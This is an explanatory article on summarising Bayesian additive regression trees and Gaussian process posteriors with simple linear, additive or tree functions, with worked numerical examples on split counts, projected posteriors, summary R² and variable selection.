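# Summarising Bayesian tree ensembles and Gaussian processes with simple functions

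## What are Bayesian tree ensembles and Gaussian processes, and why are they hard to read?

Posterior summarisation is a group of statistical methods for explaining flexible Bayesian regression models. The analyst fits the flexible model (the full model) and then looks for a much simpler function (the summary), such as a weighted sum of the inputs or a small decision tree, whose predictions are close to the full model's. Two common full models are Bayesian additive regression trees (BART) and Gaussian processes. Both predict well and estimate the uncertainty of every prediction, but neither produces a readable equation.

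### Regression and the posterior

Regression estimates how an outcome y depends on a list of inputs x = (x₁, …, x_p). If y is the price of a house, x might hold its size, age and location. The target is the regression function f(x) = E[y | x], the average price of houses with those characteristics. Single houses scatter around that average, and the standard versions of both models treat the scatter as normal noise:

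$$y = f(x) + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0, \sigma^2).$$

A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the functions f that seem plausible before anyone looks at the data. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed outcomes under each f. The rescaled product is the posterior, the distribution over functions given the data.

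The posterior of most flexible models can't be written as a formula, so software samples from it. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) builds a long chain of candidate functions, each a small random modification of the one before, under rules that make the chain visit functions in proportion to their posterior probability. Each function the software keeps is called a posterior draw and can give a prediction at any input. To predict at x, the analyst evaluates every draw there. The average of those values estimates the posterior mean, and the range from their 5th to their 95th percentile is a 90% credible interval, which contains f(x) with 90% probability if the model is right.

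### BART

A regression tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about the inputs. The questions are called splits and the end points are called leaves. Each leaf holds one number, which is the prediction for every case that lands there. *Assessing variable activity for Bayesian regression trees* (Horiguchi, Pratola and Santner, 2021) traces a case with x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.6 through a small example. The first split sends cases with x₂ below 0.7 to the left, so this case goes left. The second sends cases with x₁ below 0.2 to the left, so this case goes right and reaches a leaf. Drawn as a surface, the tree's prediction is flat on each of several rectangles and jumps at their borders. The classic method for growing a single tree from data, CART (classification and regression trees), adds one split at a time, always choosing the one that most improves the fit.

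BART adds up many trees. Chipman, George and McCulloch (2010), in *BART*, write the regression function as

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} g(x; T_j, M_j),$$

where T_j is the set of splits in tree j, M_j is its set of leaf values, and m is 200 by default. Without restraint a few big trees would do all the work, so the prior holds every tree small. A node at depth d, counting the top as zero, splits with probability 0.95/(1 + d)². The top node therefore splits with probability 0.95, its children with probability 0.24 and its grandchildren with probability 0.11. Under this prior 55% of trees have two leaves, 28% have three and only 3% have five or more.

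*StochTree* (Herren, Hahn and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind a current BART package for R and Python, gives the prior probability of a tree that splits at the top and then again on one side. With the default settings, this is 0.95 × 0.2375 × 0.7625 × 0.894², or about 0.14. The mirror image has the same probability, and these are the only two shapes with three leaves, so about 28% of trees drawn from the prior have three leaves.

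The prior also keeps the leaf values small. Chipman and colleagues rescale the outcome so that its observed range is one, then give each leaf value a normal prior centred on zero with standard deviation 0.5/(k√m), where m is the number of trees. With their defaults of k = 2 and 200 trees, the standard deviation is about 0.018, so a typical leaf shifts the prediction by less than two percent of the outcome's range.

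The MCMC sampler updates the trees one at a time. For each tree, it subtracts the predictions of the other 199 from the observed outcomes and treats what remains as the data for this tree. It proposes one change (growing a leaf into a new split, pruning a pair of leaves, changing a rule, or swapping two rules), accepts or rejects it, and then draws new leaf values. After the last tree, it draws a new noise variance, which completes the round and gives one posterior draw of f. Chipman and colleagues typically discarded the first 200 rounds and kept the next 1,000.

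BART works well. In tests on 42 real data sets, each randomly divided into training and test data 20 times, tuned BART's error was a median of 3.7% above that of the best method on the same division. The median was 5.3% for random forests (averages of many large trees) and 6.8% for boosting (trees added one after another to correct earlier errors). BART's 90% intervals were also about right in a simulation where the true f(x) was known, containing it 87% of the time at the training inputs and 93% of the time at new ones.

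### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process places the prior on f directly, with no trees or other components in between. Choose any finite set of inputs, and the values of f there follow a joint normal distribution. The kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between f(x) and f(x′), so it encodes how similar the function should be at two inputs. The usual choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

$$k(x, x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{p} \frac{(x_j - x'_j)^2}{\ell_j^2}\right),$$

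in which σ_f sets the overall amplitude and the lengthscale ℓ_j sets how far one has to move along input j before f changes much.

Because everything is normal, the posterior has an exact formula once the lengthscales and variances are fixed. Cai (2026), in *Sparsity by Default*, a survey of input selection for these models, gives the posterior mean at a new input x\* as

$$\bar f(x_*) = k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y.$$

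Here K contains the kernel values for every pair of training inputs, and k\* contains those between x\* and each training input. The prediction is a weighted sum of the new case's similarities to the cases already seen. A posterior draw at a list of inputs is one sample from a multivariate normal distribution. The computation required grows roughly with the cube of the number of observations. Petrillo (2024), in *On the Gaussian process limit of Bayesian Additive Regression Trees*, reports that with 10,000 observations the covariance matrix alone fills a gigabyte of memory.

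BART is closely related to Gaussian processes. Under the BART prior, the covariance between f(x) and f(x′) is proportional to the probability that a random tree puts x and x′ in the same leaf, and a sum of many independent trees tends towards a normal distribution. McCartan and Huang (2026), in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, prove convergence to a Gaussian process with this same-leaf kernel for trees that use one common split at each level, and argue that BART is best seen as an approximation to that limit. BART with finitely many trees still seems to predict better, though. Petrillo found that the limit of a given BART model predicts somewhat worse on average than the model itself, and becomes competitive only after tuning. On 16 data sets, McCartan and Huang got the best overall predictions from full BART, ahead of the random-tree method they derive from the limit, which needs less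 computation.

### Functions that people can read

A linear function has the form β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_p x_p, where each coefficient β_j is the change in the function's value when x_j increases by one unit and the other inputs stay fixed. An additive function is a more flexible sum of one-variable functions, h₁(x₁) + … + h_p(x_p), so a reader can plot each input's curve separately. Analysts often build these curves from splines, which are polynomial pieces that join smoothly at chosen points.

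Neither form as written can represent an interaction, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. If an extra bedroom adds more to the price in the city than in the country, bedrooms and location interact. Trees represent interactions easily, by splitting on location and then on bedrooms further down. A BART model whose trees all have a single split has no interactions and is an additive function made of steps.

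Two further tools come from the neighbouring literature. The lasso fits a linear function under a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, which pushes some of them to exactly zero and leaves a shorter list of inputs. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far a probability distribution q lies from another distribution p:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \int p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\, dy.$$

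The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions is zero only when they agree. For two normal distributions with the same variance σ², it equals the squared difference between their means divided by 2σ², so it is proportional to squared error.

### What the user has after fitting

With the default 200 trees and 1,000 posterior draws, a fitted BART model consists of 200,000 trees. If they stay near the average size that the prior implies, about two and a half leaves each, they contain about 300,000 splits in total. Reading a sample of the trees won't help much, because each one contributes only a small part of the prediction and, as Chipman and colleagues point out, many different collections of trees add up to exactly the same function. The sampler moves parts of the fit between trees as it runs, so a split in any particular tree means very little by itself.

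A Gaussian process is hard to read because its posterior mean has one weight per observation and no coefficient for any input. The closest thing to a coefficient is an input's lengthscale, and a very long one suggests that the function barely changes along that input. When Cai simulated 120 observations with one relevant and one irrelevant input, the fitted lengthscales were about 1.7 and 140, respectively, and the fitted surface was almost flat along the irrelevant input.

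Piironen and Vehtari (2015), in *Projection predictive model selection for Gaussian processes*, warn that a short lengthscale can mean that an input is strongly relevant, or only that its curve bends a lot and has little effect. Paananen, Piironen and colleagues (2017), in *Variable selection for Gaussian processes via sensitivity analysis of the posterior predictive*, tested this with eight inputs that each contributed a sine curve of equal variance to the outcome. The curves ranged from nearly straight to strongly bent. When the inputs were uniformly distributed, the usual relevance score (one over the lengthscale) was close to zero for half of them, although all eight mattered equally.

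Woody, Carvalho and Murray (2020), in *Model interpretation through lower-dimensional posterior summarization*, list what people want to learn from such a model: which inputs affect the predictions most, whether that differs across regions of the input space, and which interactions are important. Someone pricing houses will also want to know whether the price rises or falls with age, and how uncertain each answer is.

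### Why counting splits does not answer these questions

BART users have a cheap substitute in split counts. For each posterior draw, the software computes the share of all splits that use input j, and then averages over the K draws:

$$\text{share}_j = \frac{1}{K}\left(\frac{s_{j1}}{s_1} + \frac{s_{j2}}{s_2} + \dots + \frac{s_{jK}}{s_K}\right),$$

where s_jk counts the splits on input j in draw k, and s_k counts all the splits in that draw. The idea goes back to the original BART paper and remains in use. *Bayesian Hybrid Machine Learning of Gallstone Risk* (2025) applies it to medical risk factors, and *GS-BART* (2025), which extends BART to splits on graphs, keeps a version of it. *Visualizations for Bayesian Additive Regression Trees* (2022) describes an analogous count for interactions, based on how often a split on one input directly follows a split on another.

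A large share does not prove that an input has a real effect. In *Variable selection for BART*, Bleich, Kapelner and colleagues (2014) simulated 250 observations with 40 inputs, none of which had any relation to the outcome. Some shares stayed well above the expected 1/40, or 0.025, and others well below. To account for this, they shuffle the outcomes many times, refit BART to each shuffled data set, and keep only the inputs whose share in the real data exceeds what the shuffled data produce.

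The number of trees also affects how informative the split counts are. An ensemble of 200 trees has room for many splits on irrelevant inputs that have little effect, and Chipman and colleagues found that the counts separate relevant from irrelevant inputs much better when the ensemble is small. Bleich and colleagues use 20 trees to screen inputs. This is reasonable for screening, but the counts then describe a second, smaller model rather than the one whose predictions the user wanted to understand.

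Split counts also depend on the type of input, because a binary input offers only one place to split and a continuous input offers many. Luo and Daniels (2021), in *Variable Selection Using Bayesian Additive Regression Trees*, simulated an outcome containing the terms 10x₂ and 5x₁₂, with x₂ binary and x₁₂ continuous between 0 and 1. Moving x₂ from 0 to 1 changes the outcome twice as much as moving x₁₂ from 0 to 1, yet BART split more often on x₁₂. The shuffling procedure of Bleich and colleagues does not reliably correct this. In a similar simulation, it missed both relevant binary inputs, one of which shifted the outcome by ten times the standard deviation of the noise.

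The most damaging example comes from Horiguchi and colleagues, who trained BART on data from

$$f(x) = (x_1 - 0.5)(x_2 - 0.5) + 0.5\,(x_3 - 0.5),$$

with all three inputs between 0 and 1. If the inputs are independent and uniform, x₃ alone accounts for three quarters of the variance of f, and the interaction between x₁ and x₂ for the remaining quarter. The split counts nevertheless ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃.

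Horiguchi and colleagues also prove a result that explains how this can happen. Averaging the fitted ensemble over every input except x_j leaves a step function of x_j alone. Under mild conditions, the number of distinct splits on x_j equals the number of jumps in that function, whatever their height. Averaging the true function above over x₂ and x₃ leaves a constant, so x₁ has no effect on the average. But BART needs splits on x₁ to build the product term, and each distinct split adds a jump to the count, however small the jump is. Instead of counting splits, they propose using Sobol' indices, which divide the variance of f among single inputs and their interactions.

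Even a perfect ranking of variables would leave most of the users' questions unanswered, because a variable's share of splits doesn't show whether it raises or lowers the prediction, or where in the input space it does so. That information has to come from the function that the trees add up to. Partial dependence plots and Shapley values both use that function, as do Woody and colleagues, who approximate it with a simpler one.

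## How is a posterior over complex functions turned into one over simple functions?

Fitting BART or a Gaussian process produces a thousand or so posterior draws, each a complete regression function. Woody and colleagues replace every draw with the simple function closest to it. If the simple functions are straight lines, the spread of their slopes shows the posterior uncertainty about the trend. Woody, Carvalho and Murray call this second stage "fitting the fit" in their 2019 slides, *Model interpretation through posterior summarization*, because it fits the simple functions to the model's predictions instead of the observed outcomes.

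Suppose the full model has one input, the analyst cares about its values at −1, 0 and 1, and the sampler has produced three draws. Draw A takes the values (0, 1, 4), draw B takes (1, 1, 3) and draw C takes (−1, 2, 5). Their average, the posterior mean, is (0, 1.33, 4).

### The loss

The analyst picks a summary class Γ, such as all linear functions, and a list of predictive locations x̃₁, …, x̃_ñ at which the summary should match the full model. (The training inputs are the usual list, though other lists can give other answers.) A loss then scores any candidate summary γ against any regression function f:

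$$\mathcal{L}(f, \gamma) = d(f, \gamma) + q_\lambda(\gamma).$$

The term d measures how far apart the two functions' predictions are at the locations. Woody and colleagues use squared error throughout, so that

$$d(f,\gamma) = \sum_{i=1}^{\tilde n} [f(\tilde x_i) - \gamma(\tilde x_i)]^2,$$

and an analyst who cares more about some locations can give them larger weights. The term q_λ is an optional penalty on complicated summaries, with λ setting its strength. A lasso penalty removes inputs from a linear summary, and a roughness penalty keeps the curves of an additive summary smooth. A plain linear summary needs no penalty, because linearity is already a severe restriction.

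For any particular f, the best summary is the member of Γ with the smallest loss:

$$\gamma_f = \arg\min_{\gamma \in \Gamma} \mathcal{L}(f, \gamma).$$

This makes the summary a functional of f, meaning a rule that takes a function and returns something computed from it. The slides compare it to converting a risk p into odds, p/(1 − p). Converting each posterior draw of the risk gives posterior draws of the odds, with no new prior or model. In the same way, computing γ_f for each posterior draw of f gives posterior draws of γ_f.

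Even if f is curved, it has a best-fitting line, and we can estimate that line's slope like any other unknown quantity. *Model-robust regression and a Bayesian "sandwich" estimator* (2011) had already used this approach, defining a "linear trend" inside a Bayesian model that assumes neither a linear relationship nor constant noise.

### Averaging before or after the minimisation

Nobody knows the true f, so the analyst has to bring in the posterior somewhere, and there are two places to do it. One is to average the loss over the posterior and then minimise once:

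$$\hat\gamma = \arg\min_{\gamma \in \Gamma} E[\mathcal{L}(f, \gamma) \mid \text{data}].$$

The result is the point summary, a single function. The other is to minimise separately for each posterior draw:

$$\gamma^{(k)} = \arg\min_{\gamma \in \Gamma} \mathcal{L}(f^{(k)}, \gamma), \qquad k = 1, \dots, K.$$

This yields K simple functions, whose distribution is the projected posterior. The point summary is the function shown in a table or drawn as a curve, and the projected posterior gives the interval or band around it.

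In the example, the least-squares line through a draw's values at −1, 0 and 1 has slope [f(1) − f(−1)]/2, so the slopes for draws A, B and C are 2, 1 and 3. With a realistic number of draws, percentiles of the slopes give a credible interval. The share of draws with a positive slope estimates the probability that the least-squares line slopes upward. With several inputs, the share of draws in which one coefficient exceeds another estimates the probability that it is larger.

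### Why squared error leads back to the posterior mean

Averaging the loss over a thousand functions sounds expensive, but with squared error it reduces to one ordinary fit. Take a single location x and write f̂(x) for the posterior mean there. For any candidate γ,

$$f(x) - \gamma(x) = [f(x) - \hat f(x)] + [\hat f(x) - \gamma(x)].$$

Squaring the right-hand side gives two squares and a cross term. Under the posterior, the second bracket is a constant and the first has mean zero, so the cross term averages to zero. That leaves

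$$E\big[(f(x) - \gamma(x))^2 \mid \text{data}\big] = \mathrm{Var}(f(x) \mid \text{data}) + [\hat f(x) - \gamma(x)]^2.$$

The variance is the same for every candidate, so it has no influence on which one wins. Adding up over the locations and putting the penalty back,

$$\hat\gamma = \arg\min_{\gamma \in \Gamma} \big\{ d(\hat f, \gamma) + q_\lambda(\gamma) \big\}.$$

This is the original loss with f̂ in place of f, so the analyst can give standard regression software the posterior means as the outcomes. Kowal (2020) proves this in *Fast, Optimal, and Targeted Predictions using Parametrized Decision Analysis* for summaries of any parametric form and any penalty, provided that the predicted quantity has a finite second moment. Kowal's loss compares the summary with a future outcome y instead of with f, which adds the noise variance to the constant but doesn't change the best summary.

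Two special cases help check the result. If Γ contains every function and there is no penalty, the point summary is f̂ itself. If the full model and the summary are both linear, there is no penalty, and the locations are the training inputs, then the summary's coefficients are the posterior means of the model's coefficients.

The reduction has limits. Some penalties depend on f. For example, one version of the lasso penalises an input less when its coefficient in the full model is large. Kowal handles these penalties by averaging their weights over the posterior before fitting the simple function. With absolute error, the problem doesn't reduce to fitting the posterior mean, because the expected error depends on the whole distribution of f(x). For yes-or-no outcomes, Kowal replaces squared error with a loss based on the likelihood.

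A drawback of this derivation is that the variance drops out, so the point summary does not depend on how uncertain f(x) is at each location. A location where the posterior for f(x) is very wide influences the fit as much as one where it is narrow. Two full models with the same posterior mean but very different posterior variances have the same point summary, and only their projected posteriors differ.

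### When the two calculations disagree

Woody and colleagues caution that the point summary is not in general equal to the average of the projected posterior, for the same reason that the average of the odds differs from the odds at the average risk. Risks of 0.2 and 0.8 have odds of 0.25 and 4, which average about 2.1, while the average risk of 0.5 has odds of 1.

If the best summary is a linear transformation of the values of f, so that γ_f = Af for some fixed matrix A, then averaging the summaries of the draws gives the same answer as summarising the average of the draws. Least squares has this property. In the example, the projected slopes 2, 1 and 3 average 2, and the line fitted to the posterior mean also has slope 2.

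The average of the slopes fitted to the posterior draws can still equal the slope fitted to the posterior mean when the loss includes a penalty. For example, a quadratic penalty of 2b² on the slope b halves the three slopes to 1, 0.5 and 1.5. Their average is 1, which is also the penalised slope of the posterior mean.

A lasso penalty of 6|b| gives a different result. It moves each slope 1.5 units towards zero, stopping at zero if the slope reaches it. Draws A, B and C now have slopes 0.5, 0 and 1.5, which average 0.67, while the point summary has slope 0.5. They differ because draw B's slope stopped at zero, whereas subtracting the full 1.5 would have taken it to −0.5.

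Some statisticians use such a map on every draw regardless. In *Coverage of Credible Sets for Regression under Variable Selection* (2024), the full model is a linear regression whose posterior draws have no zero coefficients, and a lasso-like map makes each draw sparse. Different draws can then keep different inputs. For sparse linear summaries, Woody and colleagues instead apply the penalty once, to the posterior mean, to choose the inputs. They then project every draw onto those inputs by unpenalised least squares.

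That keeps the second step simple, but the projected posterior isn't centred on the penalised point estimate. With the penalty above, the point estimate would be 0.5, while the projected slopes would be 1, 2 and 3. Woody and colleagues use a version of the lasso that shrinks large coefficients less, which reduces the mismatch.

The problem is more basic for trees, because an average of small trees is usually not a small tree. Suppose the summary class consists of trees with one split, and there are two draws, (0, 0, 4) and (0, 2, 2). Each draw is already such a tree, but their average, (0, 1, 3), has three different values and needs two splits. The best one-split tree for that average puts the inputs −1 and 0 in one leaf and gives the values (0.5, 0.5, 3). Because the mean of the projected posterior isn't in the class, an analyst who wants a readable tree has to report the point summary or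 a single draw.

### Linear summaries

Let X be a matrix with one row for each predictive location, containing a 1 for the intercept followed by the inputs, and let f⁽ᵏ⁾ be the list of values that draw k takes at those locations. The best linear summary of the draw has the coefficients

$$\beta^{(k)} = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top f^{(k)}.$$

This is the standard least-squares formula with the draw in place of the outcomes. The matrix multiplying f⁽ᵏ⁾ is the same for all draws, so the software computes it once. Computing the whole projected posterior then takes one more matrix multiplication.

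The coefficients describe the summary, but they are easily misread as describing f. In *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks Through Variable Importance*, Ish-Horowicz, Udwin and colleagues (2019) write that increasing an input by one, with the others held constant, increases f by that input's coefficient. This holds only if f is linear. In draw A, f rises by 1 between −1 and 0 and by 3 between 0 and 1, and the summary's slope of 2 is the average of these two increases.

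The formula also requires XᵀX to be invertible, which fails when there are more inputs than locations or when some inputs are exact combinations of others. This is common in the genetic data that Crawford, Flaxman and colleagues (2018) work on in *Variable Prioritization in Nonlinear Black Box Methods*. They use the Moore-Penrose pseudo-inverse, which selects the coefficient vector with the smallest sum of squares among those that fit equally well. Ish-Horowicz and colleagues found the results unstable when inputs are highly correlated, as also happens in ordinary linear regression.

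If the posterior of f is Gaussian, the analyst can skip the sampling. Suppose that the values of f at the locations have a joint normal posterior with mean m and covariance matrix V. Any linear transformation of a normal vector is normal, so with A = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ,

$$\beta \mid \text{data} \sim N(Am,\; A V A^\top).$$

For a Gaussian process with a zero prior mean, a fixed kernel and a known noise variance σ², evaluated at the training inputs, the usual prediction formula gives the mean m = K(K + σ²I)⁻¹y, and Crawford and colleagues give the covariance matrix as

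$$V = K - K(K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} K.$$

Substituting these gives exact means and intervals for every coefficient. Crawford and colleagues treat σ² as unknown, so their sampler alternates between drawing f and drawing σ². They then transform each draw of f into coefficients and approximate the distribution of the coefficients with a single normal. BART has no formula for the exact means and intervals, so its users have to project the draws.

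The off-diagonal entries of V matter a great deal. In the example, f(−1) and f(1) each have variance 2/3 across the three draws (dividing by three), and their covariance is −2/3, because draws that start lower end higher. The variance of the slope is then

$$\tfrac14\left[\tfrac23 + \tfrac23 - 2\left(-\tfrac23\right)\right] = \tfrac23,$$

which matches the variance of the slopes 2, 1 and 3. Had the analyst known only the separate interval at each input and treated the values as independent, the answer would have been 1/3. Software that returns a prediction and a standard error for each case doesn't provide enough to compute a projected posterior. The analyst needs complete draws, or the full covariance matrix.

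The same result holds for whole functions as for lists of values. *Returning The Favour* (2023) notes that applying a linear projection to a Gaussian process produces another Gaussian process, whose draws all lie in the target class. Draws from a new Gaussian process built from a projected kernel may fall outside the class. This favours projecting the fitted posterior over trying to build the simple form into the kernel.

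### Additive summaries and the smoother matrix

An additive summary replaces each coefficient with a curve. Woody and colleagues build the curve for input j from spline basis functions η_jm, which are fixed shapes that the fit scales and adds:

$$h_j(x_j) = \sum_m \delta_{jm}\, \eta_{jm}(x_j).$$

They use nine shapes per input and require each curve to average zero over the data. Without that rule, one could raise one curve by some amount and lower another by the same amount, and the sum wouldn't change. The loss for a draw f is

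$$\sum_{i} \Big[f(\tilde x_i) - \alpha - \sum_j h_j(\tilde x_{ij})\Big]^2 + \sum_j \lambda_j \int h_j''(t)^2\, dt.$$

The integral measures how much a curve bends, and a straight line has a second derivative of zero, so it incurs no penalty.

Collect the intercept and the basis functions, evaluated at every location, into a matrix Z. The roughness penalty is quadratic in the weights δ, so one can write it as δᵀΩδ for a matrix Ω that already includes the λ's. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives δ = (ZᵀZ + Ω)⁻¹Zᵀf, and the fitted values of the summary are

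$$\gamma_f = P f, \qquad P = Z (Z^\top Z + \Omega)^{-1} Z^\top.$$

P is the smoother matrix. To get the curve for input j alone, the software sets all weights except those for input j to zero before the final multiplication by Z. *P-splines with an l1 penalty for repeated measures* (2017) gives the matrix P_j for the whole calculation. The projected posterior of the curve consists of the vectors P_j f⁽ᵏ⁾.

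Woody's function *additive_summary*, part of the R package *possum*, follows this recipe. The user supplies the fitted values of every draw and their average. The function fits an additive model to the average with standard spline software, which also chooses the λ's. It then applies the matrices from that fit to all the draws together and forms the bands from percentiles of the results. By default it evaluates each curve at 201 quantiles of the input, which is quicker than using every case.

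The article and the software differ in a way that matters to anyone coding this themselves. Woody and colleagues write P = ZVZᵀ and call V the frequentist covariance matrix of the weights. With the noise variance set to one, that matrix would be (ZᵀZ + Ω)⁻¹ZᵀZ(ZᵀZ + Ω)⁻¹, and ZVZᵀ would equal P², which smooths twice. The software's function instead calls the spline package's covariance routine with its default setting, which returns the Bayesian covariance matrix, according to RDocumentation's page on *vcov.gam*. That matrix is (ZᵀZ + Ω)⁻¹, which gives the correct P.

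The λ's stay fixed after the first fit, so the map from draw to summary is linear, and the average of the projected curves equals the point summary. Woody and colleagues call the distribution of these curves an approximation to the projected posterior. It is exact if we treat the λ's as part of the loss, and an approximation only if we think the smoothing should be chosen again for each draw. In that case, the bands leave out the uncertainty about how smooth the curves should be.

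A more serious qualification is that a penalised smoother, unlike least squares, is not a projection. A projection onto a class of functions leaves members of the class unchanged, so applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. *Generalized Additive Model Selection* (2015) describes a one-input smoother using a basis in which the smoother matrix multiplies each basis pattern by its own factor between 0 and 1. The constant and the straight line have a factor of 1, which agrees with *Bayesian views of generalized additive modelling* (2019), where the spline penalty leaves the linear term free. Patterns with more bends have smaller factors.

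Draw A shows the effect. Any function on three points is the sum of a constant, a straight line and a multiple of the bent pattern (1, −2, 1). Suppose the smoother halves the bent part. It then turns draw A from (0, 1, 4) into (−0.17, 1.33, 3.83), and a second application gives (−0.25, 1.5, 3.75). An exact projection onto additive functions would have left draw A unchanged, because a function of only one input is already additive.

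*Bayesian inference in high-dimensional models* (2021) likewise notes that lasso-type maps aren't projections, because of the penalty, and instead uses the broader term "immersion posterior" for the distribution that such a map produces. The name "projected posterior" is still used for additive summaries, but the bands around their curves describe Pf, a smoothed version of the best additive approximation. If the full posterior has little uncertainty about a sharp bend in an effect, every draw has the bend and the smoother flattens it in every draw, so the bands can be narrow around a curve that is too flat. Whether the bands contain the true curve also depends on the full model.

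### Summary R² and interval inflation

A best approximation can still be a bad one. Woody and colleagues measure its quality with two numbers. Summary R² is the share of the variation in f over the predictive locations that the summary reproduces:

$$R^2_\gamma = 1 - \frac{d(f, \gamma)}{d(f, \bar f)},$$

where f̄ is the constant function equal to the average of f over the locations, and d is again the sum of squared differences there. Summary R² resembles the ordinary R² of a regression, except that the target is the full model's function and not the data. A summary R² of 1 means that the summary matches the model perfectly, even if the model predicts badly.

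Each draw and its own summary give one value of summary R², so summary R² has a posterior distribution too. The results for the three draws and their average are as follows.

| Function | Values at −1, 0, 1 | Slope | Variation in f | Left over by the line | Summary R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw A | 0, 1, 4 | 2 | 8.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Draw B | 1, 1, 3 | 1 | 2.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Draw C | −1, 2, 5 | 3 | 18.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
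| Posterior mean | 0, 1.33, 4 | 2 | 8.30 | 0.30 | 0.96 |

The summary R² averages 0.89 over the draws but is 0.96 for the posterior mean. Part of the difference comes from cancellation. Draws A and B bend and draw C is straight, so the posterior mean bends less than A or B. The line leaves an average residual of 0.44 for the draws and only 0.30 for their mean. In a real model with thousands of draws that wiggle in different places, the posterior mean can be far smoother than any single draw and therefore much easier to summarise.

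In this example, though, cancellation explains the smaller part of the gap. Pooled across the three draws, the leftover variation is 1.33 out of 29.33, which gives an R² of 0.95, so cancellation accounts only for the step from 0.95 to 0.96. The rest of the gap arises because the plain average of 0.89 gives each draw equal weight. Draw B is nearly flat, so a small misfit amounts to a quarter of its variation, and its low R² counts as much in the average as the R² of the much steeper draw C.

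The posterior mean doesn't always have a higher summary R² than the individual draws. For example, the draws (0, 1, 4) and (4, 1, 0), one rising and one falling, each have a summary R² of 0.92. Their mean is (2, 1, 2), whose best-fitting line is flat, so its summary R² is zero. Averaging cancels the draws' opposite trends but keeps the bend they share. An analyst who reports a single summary R² should therefore state which function it refers to.

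A third version compares every draw with a single summary. *A function for computing the summary R-squared* (Woody, 2022) allows this, although it normally pairs each draw with its own summary. For the point summary in the example, this gives 0.92 for draw A, −0.01 for draw B and 0.88 for draw C. The value for B is negative because the point summary is twice as steep as B's best line and so fits B slightly worse than a constant would. These lower values reflect both the model's uncertainty about the trend and the misfit of a straight line.

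Summary R² ignores the noise in the outcomes. Interval inflation takes it into account:

$$\phi_\gamma = \frac{\sqrt{\tilde n^{-1} \sum_i [\tilde y_i - \gamma(\tilde x_i)]^2}}{\sigma} - 1.$$

The numerator is the typical error when the summary predicts the outcomes ỹ_i at the locations, and σ is the full model's noise standard deviation. If φ is 0.10, prediction intervals have to be roughly 10% wider when the summary replaces the model. The 10% is approximate because the full model's intervals also include uncertainty about f. Woody (2022), in *Inflation of stdev*, computes φ for each draw with that draw's σ. When outcomes at the locations are unobserved, Woody and colleagues suggest simulating them from the model.

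The two measures are closely linked. If the noise is unrelated to the summary's errors, the average squared error against the outcomes is about σ² plus the average squared difference between f and γ. Writing Var(f) for the variance of f over the locations,

$$\phi_\gamma \approx \sqrt{1 + (1 - R^2_\gamma)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{\sigma^2}} - 1.$$

A summary can thus miss much of f and still predict nearly as well as the full model, as long as the noise is large. This happens in a simulation by Woody and colleagues, who generated 2,500 outcomes on a square grid from a smooth function of two interacting inputs, with a noise variance of 0.25, and fitted a Gaussian process. The linear summary had an R² of 76% and the additive summary 82%, so even the additive summary missed nearly a fifth of the variation in the fitted surface. Yet φ was only 7.6% for the linear summary and 5.7% for the additive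 one. These figures imply that the surface had a variance of about 0.16, well below that of the noise.

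## How are the variables in a linear summary chosen?

A linear summary of a model with 50 inputs has 50 coefficients, which is too many for most readers. Bayesian statisticians have usually shortened the list through the prior, by giving each coefficient a good chance of being zero or close to it. Posterior summarisation uses the prior only to describe what the analyst believes about the coefficients. It shortens the list after the fit, using a loss that describes how much accuracy a reader would give up for fewer coefficients.

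The idea is older than BART. Lindley (1968) studied how to predict from a linear regression when some inputs will be unavailable at prediction time, as Piironen, Paasiniemi and Vehtari (2018) recount in *Projective Inference in High-dimensional Problems*. MacEachern (2001) developed linear summaries for nonparametric models, and Woody and colleagues trace their approach to that work. They also build directly on Hahn and Carvalho (2014), whose *Decoupling Shrinkage and Selection in Bayesian Linear Models* derives a short list of inputs from a loss function. Hahn and Carvalho cite neither Lindley nor MacEachern, and believed their loss was the first proposed for this purpose.

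### Why the posterior doesn't pick a short list

If the full model is itself a linear regression, y = Xβ + ε, the analyst can use a spike-and-slab prior, which gives each coefficient some probability of being exactly zero, or a horseshoe prior, which pulls small coefficients strongly towards zero and barely changes large ones. Under either prior, the posterior mean generally has no zeros, so the analyst needs a further rule to select variables. A common rule keeps every input whose posterior probability of having a nonzero coefficient exceeds one half, which gives the median probability model. Barbieri and Berger proved in 2004 that this model predicts best if the inputs are uncorrelated, but Hahn and Carvalho point out that real data almost never meet this condition.

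Rules that judge one coefficient at a time can miss relevant inputs when those inputs are correlated, as Piironen and colleagues show in a simulation. They generated 50 observations in which half of the inputs were noisy copies of one hidden signal, each with a correlation of about 0.63 with the outcome. With four inputs, a regression with a normal prior clearly separated both relevant coefficients from zero. With 50 inputs, the intervals for all 25 relevant coefficients overlapped zero, even though the outcomes and the first two inputs were identical in both data sets. Each relevant input had 24 substitutes, so the model could predict well without any one of them.

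### A charge for every input

Hahn and Carvalho suppose that measuring an input costs something. The user will predict new outcomes Ỹ at n predictive locations with a linear function Xb, and pays λ for every nonzero coefficient in b:

$$\mathcal{L}(\tilde Y, b) = \lambda \|b\|_0 + \frac{1}{n}\|\tilde Y - Xb\|^2,$$

where ‖b‖₀ is the number of nonzero coefficients. Averaging over the noise and the posterior splits the squared error as in the earlier derivation for a general f. With β̄ for the posterior mean of β, Σ for its posterior covariance matrix and σ̄² for the posterior mean of σ², the expected loss is

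$$\lambda \|b\|_0 + \frac{1}{n}\|X\bar\beta - Xb\|^2 + \frac{1}{n}\mathrm{tr}(X^\top X \Sigma) + \bar\sigma^2.$$

The trace term is the average posterior variance of the full model's fitted values. Neither it nor σ̄² contains b, so both drop out:

$$b_\lambda = \arg\min_b \Big\{ \lambda \|b\|_0 + \frac{1}{n}\|X\bar\beta - Xb\|^2 \Big\}.$$

The larger λ is, the fewer coefficients stay nonzero.

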